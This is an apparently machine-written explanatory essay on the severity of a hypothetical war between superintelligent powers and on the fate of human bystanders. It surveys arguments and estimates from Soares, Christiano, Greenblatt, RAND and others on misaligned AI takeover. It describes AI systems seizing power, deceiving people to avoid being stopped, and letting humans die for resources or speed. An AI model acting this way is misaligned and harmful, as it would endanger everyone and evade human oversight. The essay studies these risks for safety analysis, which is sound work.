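# How destructive a war between superintelligent powers would be, and what would happen to the humans caught in it

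## What a war between superintelligent powers would be, and how its severity is measured

A war between superintelligent powers is a hypothetical armed conflict in which each side gets its decisions, research and weapons from artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The combatants may be states, factions, or AI systems that no human controls. Nearly everyone would be a bystander, meaning a human who neither fights nor makes decisions in the war, whichever side's territory they live in.

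The severity of a war is the harm it does once it has begun, including the harm to bystanders. Severity is separate from how likely the war is to begin. For example, weapons terrible enough to frighten every government may make war rarer but worse when it happens.

No war between superintelligent powers has happened, and few authors have written about one directly. Most of the evidence comes from the record of past wars, models of climate and factory growth, and arguments about AI takeover that were not written with war in mind. The rest consists of individual authors' guesses, not all of them careful.

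As of October 2026, no superintelligence exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs or field mice. They treat both as still to come, though they note that a few scholars think AGI has already arrived. AI coding agents are now crucial to engineering new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably an early stage of a loop in which AI improves AI. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade. The race they have in mind is between the United States and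 China.

### Three kinds of war

Governments could fight one another through AI. Ministers and generals would still choose the war's aims, at least formally, while machines picked targets, ran cyberattacks and designed new weapons. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario from Marine Corps University, the United States government takes emergency powers to seize control of OpenAI's systems and similar ones. Societies with this technology make a century of progress in several years and become very rich. They also prepare for war, as the free world and its authoritarian rivals are in a new cold war.

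AI systems with goals of their own could also fight each other without any government in command. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this possibility in asking whether humanity would be safer with one superintelligence or many. If one AI in ten shares human values, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler with a single superintelligence. In a large population, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, which may be enough to bargain with. They therefore tentatively prefer many, but their main worry is war. If the systems fight a long and fruitless war, humanity may become a "civilian casualty" of a conflict that has nothing to do with it.

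Whether the fighting would be long is something they partly model. Let AT be the time that the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT the time that the second needs to prepare a defence, and LT the time by which the second lags behind the first. The first system wins outright whenever

AT < LT + DT.

In one example, the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, and the first system is almost certain to win. Both systems survive only if an attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined, and a long war is possible only if both survive. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out bystanders. Its two systems cannot negotiate to avoid fighting, and an attack either succeeds completely or fails. A quick victory might spare bystanders the war but leave them with a victor that has no use for them.

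The remaining possibility is a mixed war, in which one side still answers to humans and the other is an AI system pursuing its own ends. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines a similar case, though it considers AI of broadly human ability rather than superintelligence. It uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool of political science. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off. Goldstein argues that the two sides may still fail to reach one because each misjudges the other's strength or cannot trust the other to keep a deal. He expects both problems to be especially common between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are so hard to measure. A war between governments could also become a mixed war if one of them lost control of its own AI systems during the fighting.

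The kind of war matters to bystanders because it determines who values them. Two governments at war each have a population that they want to keep alive and that the enemy can threaten, but two AI systems may have no such population. In a war between a government and an AI system, only the government is sure to have one, so the AI system can make a threat that the government may not be able to make in return.

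### The scale of severity

Mass death, the mildest grade, covers wars that kill millions or even billions of people but leave civilisation largely functioning. It has no agreed minimum death toll. "Global catastrophic risk", the usual term for disasters of this size, also lacks a single precise definition, according to the review article *Extinction of the human species*. Civilisational collapse is the loss of the industry, trade and government that support most of the population, though some people survive. Extinction is the death of every human.

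According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or if its prospects of a good future suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides the category into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. A war can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if most people survive it.

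In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin (2024) describes a scenario he calls "2084". China gains a monopoly on advanced AI, seizes Taiwan and its chip plants, and absorbs one country after another through economic pressure and AI-driven warfare, until a single totalitarian state rules the world. This could happen without killing more than a small part of humanity, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove the regime. A war that killed four billion people, about half of those now alive, would not be existential, however, if the survivors rebuilt. According to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a collapse counts only if it is both global and irreversible.

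The category is hard to apply because calling an outcome irreversible is a forecast. When a conqueror takes the last free capital, nobody knows whether the regime will last twenty years or forever. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by how events turn out or by what one could expect at the time. Deaths are easier to establish, and most of the quantitative evidence is about them.

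A war kills people directly, through weapons such as bombs, drones or a released pathogen, and indirectly, through the hunger, disease and lost services it causes. A diabetic who dies in a blacked-out city because the insulin ran out counts as an indirect death. Researchers estimate indirect deaths by comparing the deaths that occurred with the number expected in peacetime. They have to choose the period to compare, which is one reason totals for the same war can differ so much. The distinction matters a great deal here because a war in which both sides attacked only data centres and power stations might kill few people directly but very many indirectly.

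Humans who take no part in the fighting can have four roles. A target is someone a combatant sets out to kill. A hostage is someone whose possible death serves to influence a combatant that values them. A collateral victim dies because of an attack on something else, or because of what the war does to food, air or water. An ignored bystander survives because no combatant has a reason to come near. People can move from one role to another during a war. In one of Martin's scenarios, civilians first die as collateral victims, and once the damage is great enough, one side starts to attack the enemy population on purpose.

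### From the artilect war to the Center on Long-Term Risk

By 1997, Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who worked on artificial brains, was describing a future conflict between Cosmists, who want to build machines of godlike intelligence called "artilects" (artificial intellects), and Terrans, who want to prevent it. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post, summarises a *Wired* interview with him. It also discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that once AIs had moved into space, they would leave the Earth alone for some time, an early version of the scenario in which humans are ignored bystanders.

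*Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) describes a war between Cosmists, who want to build superintelligent machines called artilects, and Terrans, who oppose building them. Terrans believe that artilects might one day exterminate humanity as a pest, and they are ready to kill the Cosmists first to prevent it. The Cosmists arm themselves in anticipation. De Garis estimated that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century. He extended that trend to the late twenty-first century and its weapons, and arrived at billions of deaths, or "gigadeaths".

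The extrapolation is easiest to check in de Garis's later paper *The Artilect War*, which graphs deaths in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. (By then, his figure for political deaths in the twentieth century had risen to 300 million.) The death toll grew fifty- to a hundredfold in the about 130 years between the first of these wars and the last. The same growth over another 130 years would bring it to between 2.5 and 10 billion in the 2070s, and the upper figure is more than the number of people now alive.

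The forecast of "billions" does follow from the curve, but the curve has only three points, each a very large war of its age. It omits the eighty years since 1945, in which no war has come near the toll of the Second World War. De Garis does not explain which weapons would do the killing, or why the trend should hold. A gigadeath, or one billion deaths, is also a very large unit, equal to about one person in eight today. Eight billion deaths would be nearly everyone, so a forecast of "billions" could mean that most of humanity survives or that almost nobody does.

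His war is not quite a war between superintelligent powers either, because humans kill humans before the artilects exist. The Terrans have to strike that early because they would lose if they waited.

The fullest early treatment of a war in which advanced AI does the fighting is Martin's overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the worst outcomes advanced AI could bring. Martin sets AI takeover aside and considers what people might do with aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its operators intend. One of his first examples is an extinction-level war. The overview grew out of a 2019 survey on AI catastrophes, in which researchers' median estimates gave around 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios. Their median confidence in their estimates was only two out of seven.

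Martin wrote two war stories and scored each from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity. In "The 60 Second War", China invades Taiwan while both superpowers are racing to build AGI. Each has spent years automating its weapons research, and neither is sure that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The war escalates to drone swarms, engineered pathogens and advanced nuclear weapons faster than any leader can stop it. The scattered groups who survive are too small to replace themselves. Martin gives this story 4 for plausibility and 9 for severity. He says its most contentious part is that both sides would build and then use weapons with so little military purpose. In "Catalytic Conflict", a Russian monitoring system mistakes an exercise for an attack, NATO panics and strikes first, and a full nuclear war follows. He gives that story 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity.

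He says the scores rest on intuition. A severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe, but if 7 meant a 70% chance of one, that would be hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that nuclear wars by themselves probably do not threaten extinction, unless a nuclear war that left survivors would usually make recovery permanently impossible. The scores are better read as a ranking, in which a war with new AI-designed weapons is more severe than a nuclear war that AI only sets off, which is plausible.

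### Three views and what divides them

Some authors expect everyone to die as a side effect of an AI's pursuit of its own goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, contains 14 versions of this argument from 12 speakers: a very capable AI has goals unrelated to human welfare, gathers resources to serve them, and displaces humanity because most possible goals have no place for it. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the AI does not need to be malicious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) emphasises another factor, technology that favours attack over defence. These arguments are about AI against humanity. Applying them to a war between AI powers also requires assuming that two indifferent powers in a hurry would be at least as dangerous to bystanders as one with time to spare.

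Others accept that billions might die but still expect survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* cites a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, who said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI is that killing close to all humans is incredibly difficult. The paper also notes that many people would probably survive even a global nuclear war.

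A third group expects such wars to stay limited. According to *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an AI attack could disable chosen systems without the collateral damage of a nuclear weapon. The essay adds that leaders who would hesitate to use a nuclear weapon may not hesitate to launch such an attack, so wars could become milder and more frequent. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from history instead. Different species and human groups with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements short of catastrophe.

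Much of the dispute is about physical quantities. Nobody knows how many weapons automated factories could produce during a war, whether the Earth would stay habitable if the war were fought on it, or how many people would survive the loss of electricity, supply chains and food. Past wars offer some guide to the death toll if wars between machines resemble them.

The rest of the dispute concerns what combatants would want. A population that no longer staffs the factories or the army may not be worth attacking, though it could still serve as a hostage against an enemy that cares about it. Keeping it alive would mean giving up some speed, resources or military advantage, which a combatant might refuse to do. It is also unclear whether restraint can survive automation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a summary of Martin's work, says that automated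 command might make military decisions more precise and considered, but might also speed up escalation.

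## The view that humanity would die as a by-product of the war

The argument for expecting extinction starts with the case of a single AI that is not at war. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence truly indifferent to people and all other sentient creatures would destroy them all, because it could use the resources they live on and would be safer without them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's version of the argument, in which someone with nothing against ants builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill in the valley.

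### Soares's argument from indifference

Living things store energy, and an AI that burned them could think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone in years, that the biosphere holds about as much energy as it receives from ten days of sunlight. He thinks even a small head start matters to an AI that wants as much as possible, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. The Sun would provide far more energy than the biosphere. If the AI enclosed it to capture its output, the Earth would freeze, killing everyone without a direct attack.

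Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would take any resource that yields more energy than collecting it requires. The obvious objection is that the AI could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone, but he answers that it does not have to choose between them.

His argument from safety is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all well enough to prevent that. One commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that running several superintelligent guards for every living person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive, and far less than a trillionth of the resources such an AI would own.

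Soares uses horses to show the limit of his claim. Their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain do so because some people like having them around. Similarly, an AI that liked having people around would not kill them. After critics objected, he added a note to the top of the post clarifying that it covers only an AI with no concern for humanity at all. He also believes that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely, but the post does not argue for this.

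He and Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the case at length in a book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that humans would lose control of superhuman AI by default. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

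### Why war raises the price of sparing people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the post. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he does not think Soares has explained why the figure should be so high.

He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Leaving people alive would also slow it down, because building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month, which would barely reduce the resources it could eventually reach. A very powerful AI also wouldn't need to kill people to be safe from them. He says even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion.

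Keeping humans alive would take so few resources that almost any preference about people would outweigh the saving from letting them die. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend much more than that on many things, including gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Even a billionth, the top of his range, is only $100,000 a year. An AI with an equally faint concern for the civilisation that built it would let people live, though one with an equally faint dislike of them might not. Explaining humanity's death by indifference therefore requires a mind with no preference about humanity in either direction, and Christiano knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would make anyone confident of that.

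AI systems in conflict would together lose almost nothing if they all waited a few days, but one that waits alone may leave its rival with a much larger share of everything. To avoid losing, a combatant may therefore have to build as fast as it can, or seize the land and power that people live on. Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources in peacetime, but in a war lowers its chance of winning everything by one percentage point. The expected loss in the war is then a hundredth of everything, or ten million times as much. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people's sake would spare them in peacetime but not in the war. The actual wartime loss depends on how fast each side's industry can grow.

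This makes the argument from war stronger than the argument from indifference, because it also covers AI systems that care about people a little. In a war, even the energy stored in living things would have some importance. It equals only ten days of sunshine, which is negligible over the lifetime of a star, but a combatant might burn forests for it if a single week could decide the war.

Christiano listed two other causes that he thinks are more likely than complete indifference:

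- Weak AI systems may kill many people while they are taking over. They may threaten humans and carry out the threats, or have no other way to be sure that humans are harmless. He regards this as basically the same problem as war between AI systems, since a weak AI is also fighting an opponent close to its own strength.
- An AI may want something other than the most resources. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay colonising space, or just not like humans very much.

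These are rough judgements, and Christiano says he has not thought about the question much. His 50% covers all the causes together, and he gave no separate probability for deaths caused by war. The figure also refers to billions of deaths rather than extinction, and Ryan Greenblatt explicitly distinguishes the two in his estimates in the same thread.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of unintended human extinction without a war between states. In the story, robots become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels on farmland earn more than crops do. Food runs short, pollution that does not affect machines poisons people, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years. Superintelligent powers at war would have the same reason to take farmland, and the need to defeat an enemy would give them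 another.

In their story of a war between states, robots first make each country self-sufficient, so trade no longer gives governments a reason to keep the peace. Tens of millions of drones guard the borders, and leaders who want to look tough program them with red lines. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones retaliate too hard and cross another. Leaders who try to stop this look weak to their own voters. The machines keep fighting as the people they were built to defend die, and in the end almost no humans are left.

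Critch and Tsimerman class this war as an intentional killing, even though nobody set out to kill everyone. They borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a person who shoots at one man and kills another is still a murderer. Most of the dead would still be collateral victims in the sense used here. They offer their stories as possibilities, and the war story never explains how the fighting would reach people far from any border or data centre, so it accounts for mass death but not for extinction.

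### When humans are in command

Governments care about their own people, but fear of defeat might still lead them to risk everyone's lives. Suppose a country's leaders believe that a new AI-designed weapon has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and that without it they have a 99% chance of losing the war. If they see defeat as the end of their nation, they may well build the weapon.

Rendall and colleagues quote a similar argument from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. In an AI race, the same thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If several powers took that gamble at once, they would be playing "global Russian roulette".

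The leaders do not have to think defeat is as bad as extinction. Let extinction be worth 0, victory 1, and defeat some value d in between. If the weapon wins the war whenever it does not kill everyone, building it is worth 0.9. Refusing it is worth 0.01 + 0.99d. Building it is the better choice whenever

d < 0.90.

So a leader who thinks that living under the enemy would be 80% as good as winning should still take the gamble. If the weapon gives only an even chance of victory when it does not kill everyone, the threshold drops to about 81%, which is still just above the leader's 80%.

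The leader's choice depends largely on whose lives they count. A leader who gave full weight to neutral countries and future generations would see defeat as much closer to victory than to extinction, and would refuse the weapon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says, in discussing the limits of its model, that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. That seems right, but a mild preference for conquest would not be enough to make a leader refuse the weapon with these odds. They would have to see defeat as nearly as good as victory.

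Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case of leaders taking a very large risk. The United States risked nuclear war, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left survivors, and both governments backed away from it. The crisis is therefore good evidence that leaders will risk millions of lives, but weaker evidence that they would risk everyone's.

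It might seem that a terrible enough danger would eventually stop both sides. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. His model is of a race to deploy AGI, and its main result survives in a much simpler version. Let V be the value of deploying first, S the value of coming second, p the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe, and D the cost of that catastrophe to each side. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, the payoffs are:

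- going first: (1 − p)V − pD
- going second: (1 − p)S − pD

The difference is (1 − p)(V − S). D cancels out, so each side wants to go first however bad the catastrophe would be. A larger D makes deployment a bad bet in more cases without making anyone less likely to deploy. Tan calls the conditions in which rational rivals deploy anyway the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

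In a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result. They model two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. A state that pauses lowers the danger to both itself and its rival, so it still has reason to weigh the harm of a catastrophe. If that harm is great enough compared with the value of winning safely, both states pause out of self-interest. In some conditions, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race.

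Neither paper models a war. Which one is the better guide depends on whether a side can reduce the danger by surrendering. Surrender would usually end a war between two powers, and the risk of extinction with it, so Tan's D would not cancel. D would cancel if the enemy were going to use the same dangerous weapons anyway, perhaps against a third power, or if the losing side expected the winner's AI to escape control and kill everyone.

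### The argument as a set of premises

With the human-ruled version included, the argument runs as follows.

1. Two or more superintelligent powers of similar strength fight, or expect to fight, for long enough that how fast they grow affects who wins. (Empirical.)
2. A small lead in speed or resources gives one side a much larger share of what they are fighting over. (Empirical.)
3. Keeping bystanders alive costs a combatant some of its speed, resources or military advantage. (Empirical.)
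4. Each combatant would rather let the bystanders die, or run a serious risk of it, than pay that cost. (A claim about values, though also a prediction about which AI systems people will build and which leaders will be in charge.)
5. The combatants do not agree to bear the cost together. (Empirical.)
6. The damage reaches every human, or the winner kills the survivors. (Empirical.)

If all six are true, humanity dies. Nobody has measured any of them, and they are supported only by guesses, stories and simple models. The argument also fails if any one of them is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%.

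The claim that the damage would reach everyone has the least support. In Christiano's most plausible scenario, rapid industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate. Whether it would is a question of physics that he does not try to settle in his comment.

### Peace, rivalry and quick victories

AI systems might make peace before they had done that much damage. One participant in the thread under Soares's post compares them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else, and expects their conflicts to end in a negotiated settlement. Another warns that AI systems could divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Peace would still help people, because the AI systems would no longer be in a hurry. Sparing people would require no more sacrifice than it does in peacetime, so an AI that cared about them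 even slightly could spare them.

Rivalry between AI systems might even protect people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that these systems are misaligned, greedy and stronger than humans, but that people can move from one system's territory to another's. A system that takes everything from its population drives people to a rival, so it has a reason to take less. This may work in peacetime, but only if people own or produce something worth taking and are able to leave. A war could easily close the borders, and robots could make human labour worthless.

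Soares questions Christiano's argument because he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage and cut them short. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model gives the same result when one side has a long enough lead. A winner with no rival has no reason to hurry and can spare people with no more resources than it would need in peacetime, unless it is completely indifferent to them.

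The winner may well not be so quick. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces from a first strike. However, the participant who made the colonial comparison gives no more than an 80% chance that several groups would be competing, and expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than six months. At that speed, a rival six months behind might be too weak to resist much.

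A short war could also follow a long build-up. Two AI systems that expect to fight each other have a strong reason to expand as fast as they can beforehand, so they may already have covered the farmland with solar panels before one of them wins a war that lasts an afternoon.

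## The view that many would die but humanity would survive

Many people who think advanced AI could kill billions still expect some people to survive. They give two independent arguments. The first is that more than eight billion people are spread across nearly every climate on Earth, and reaching all of them would be very hard. The second is that an AI able to kill everyone may prefer not to.

On some moral views, a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed nearly everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. His argument appears in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

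### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most systematic version of the physical argument comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". One convincing scenario would refute it, but only if it left no survivors.

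They worked through nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, describes three ways an AI might bring about nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. The RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired them all, Vermeer says, they would be too few to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. He therefore expects some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

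The team was less sure about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He also thinks deliberate design could probably push lethality close to 100%. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find them and kill them by other means. The team could not say whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

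Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. Vermeer and colleagues call this a true extinction threat, but they could not see what AI in particular would contribute to it.

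They concluded that an AI would need four things on any of the three routes: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. They therefore consider extinction implausible unless somebody is trying to cause it, and very difficult to bring about even then.

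### How far the result applies to war

A superintelligent power at war would probably meet three of RAND's four requirements for causing extinction, or not need to meet them. It would already control factories and weapons. If robots built and repaired its machines, it would not need humans to maintain them. It would not need to hide its actions, since bystanders could not stop it. But it would probably lack the fourth requirement, the goal of causing extinction, because combatants generally fight to defeat each other. If RAND is right that extinction has to be deliberate, most such wars would leave survivors.

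Part of RAND's case for that claim depends on peacetime conditions, though. RAND argued that nobody could heat the planet that much by accident, because they would have to hide the work from human observers, and anyone hiding it must know what it is for. That reasoning fails in a war where nobody needs to hide. A power building factories as fast as it could might ruin the atmosphere without wanting to, as in the scenario Christiano thinks most likely. The figure of 12,000 warheads also counts only existing weapons built by human industry, and an automated economy could build more.

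The report contains two further reasons for caution, both quoted by The Sociable. An attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to reach everybody. A population large enough to recover could also die out later because it would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

Critics of the RAND study object that a superintelligence would not be limited to three methods that people have already thought of. The usual reply is that the critics never name a fourth. This is partly persuasive, since even a very intelligent machine has to work with physical tools, and nobody can examine a method that nobody has described. But it does not rule out other methods. A general asked in 1900 to list every way of destroying a city would not have listed the atomic bomb. RAND's list may well be incomplete, but the critics have not shown that any method missing from it would kill the last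 few thousand people.

Conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had won control this way could then kill the rest by any method, over any length of time, with nobody able to resist. The constraints RAND identifies apply mostly to an attacker that has to succeed before people can respond, so after a conquest, people's survival would depend on what the victor wants.

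### Greenblatt's estimates for an AI takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from that situation and doesn't rely on people being numerous or scattered. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he expects, like Soares, that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason to keep humans alive. But he thinks extinction is the less likely result, because the AIs may well have such a reason.

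He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then alive will die in expectation. He also guesses that there is about a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He defines a takeover as AIs that no human group controls seizing effectively all power, rather than gaining it through deals that they then honour. He counts people as dead if an AI alters them so drastically against their will that they become someone else, but not if they agree to have their minds copied into a computer.

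Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The notes are useful mainly because he shows how he reached his totals, which have three parts.

Industrial growth is the largest. Like Christiano, he thinks that protecting people from it would probably cost an AI less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so a very slight concern for humans could be enough. He puts the chance of at least that much concern at about 85%. The concern might come from the AI's own preferences, or from a deal with some other party that cares about humans, such as aliens the AI expects to meet. He then allows a 20% chance that slight concern fails to protect people anyway, which gives

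0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7.

He raises this to about 75% because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal, by which he means more than a thousandth of its motivation, and because some AIs may not want rapid growth at all. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself may also be deadly. An AI might kill people because it could not win otherwise, or to secure its power, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

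Finally, an AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it could end up with strange preferences about them. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

The extinction figures add up to

0.15 + (0.85 × 0.05) + 0.04 ≈ 0.23,

which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half of humanity.

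The total depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, because training a mind to value living humans for their own sake would require most of alignment to have gone right already. If the figure is 15%, slight concern would save people in about 12% of takeovers instead of 68%. Nobody has data that would settle which estimate is closer.

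Other critics think Greenblatt has misunderstood what slight concern would look like. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI could sincerely prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, yet still give up the humans for one more galaxy. Greenblatt, however, uses "concern" to mean a willingness to give up a small fraction of whatever one has, however large that fraction is in absolute terms. People often behave like this. Most would not kill a planet full of aliens to become slightly richer, whatever the gain was in absolute terms. Whether an AI would do the same depends on how training shapes its values, which is the main point in dispute.

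### What happens to the estimates in a war

These figures are guesses about what would happen if AI took over. They are not estimates for a war, and they do not cover a war that leaves a human government in charge.

Greenblatt addresses something close to a war between AI systems. He gives a 20% chance that an AI's slight concern for people would fail to protect them, and this includes three kinds of case. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values. It might make a mistake, or never get round to such a minor priority. Or several AIs might be in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow down, so that any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by protecting people.

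A long war between evenly matched AI systems would be a race of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs with only slight concern for people never protect anyone in such a war, but that AIs that care a good deal, a case he gives a 30% chance, still protect everyone. People's chance of surviving the industrial growth would then fall from about 75% to about 30%. Even 30% may be too high. In the earlier example, where sparing people lowers a combatant's chance of winning by one percentage point, an AI willing to give up only a thousandth of everything would still let them die.

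Deaths from the fighting would probably rise too. Redwood Research expects weaker AIs to kill more people while seizing power, because they have fewer other ways to be sure of winning. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it also is that at least one would gain from mass death. But an AI may need human allies for a while, and it would lose them if it killed people indiscriminately.

The motivational argument is therefore weakest in a long war between equals, where the view that humanity would survive depends most on the physical argument.

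### Whether the survivors could rebuild

Very little has been written about whether the descendants of any survivors would recover. 80,000 Hours points out that no university has a department for studying this, and says that Luisa Rodriguez, now on its staff, may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

In a study of 2020 for the Forethought Foundation, Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She presents it as a first step and records how long she spent on each part, which ranged from under an hour to ten hours. She considers three cases:

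- Half of humanity dies, but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely.
- A nuclear war kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and cools the planet, leaving 800 million survivors. Hundreds of millions more might starve or die in fights over food, but she still thinks extinction very unlikely.
- Nuclear and biological weapons together kill 99.99% of people, leaving 800,000. She thinks extinction fairly unlikely, with much less confidence.

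She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The smallest population that could repopulate the Earth is perhaps 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes.

The survivors would have some time to learn how to live without industry. If billions of people survived, the food in shops and warehouses would last for several months to a year. If only 800,000 did, it would spoil before they could eat it all. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contained most of the knowledge that would have saved explorers such as the members of the Franklin expedition, who were well equipped but died slowly in an Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food.

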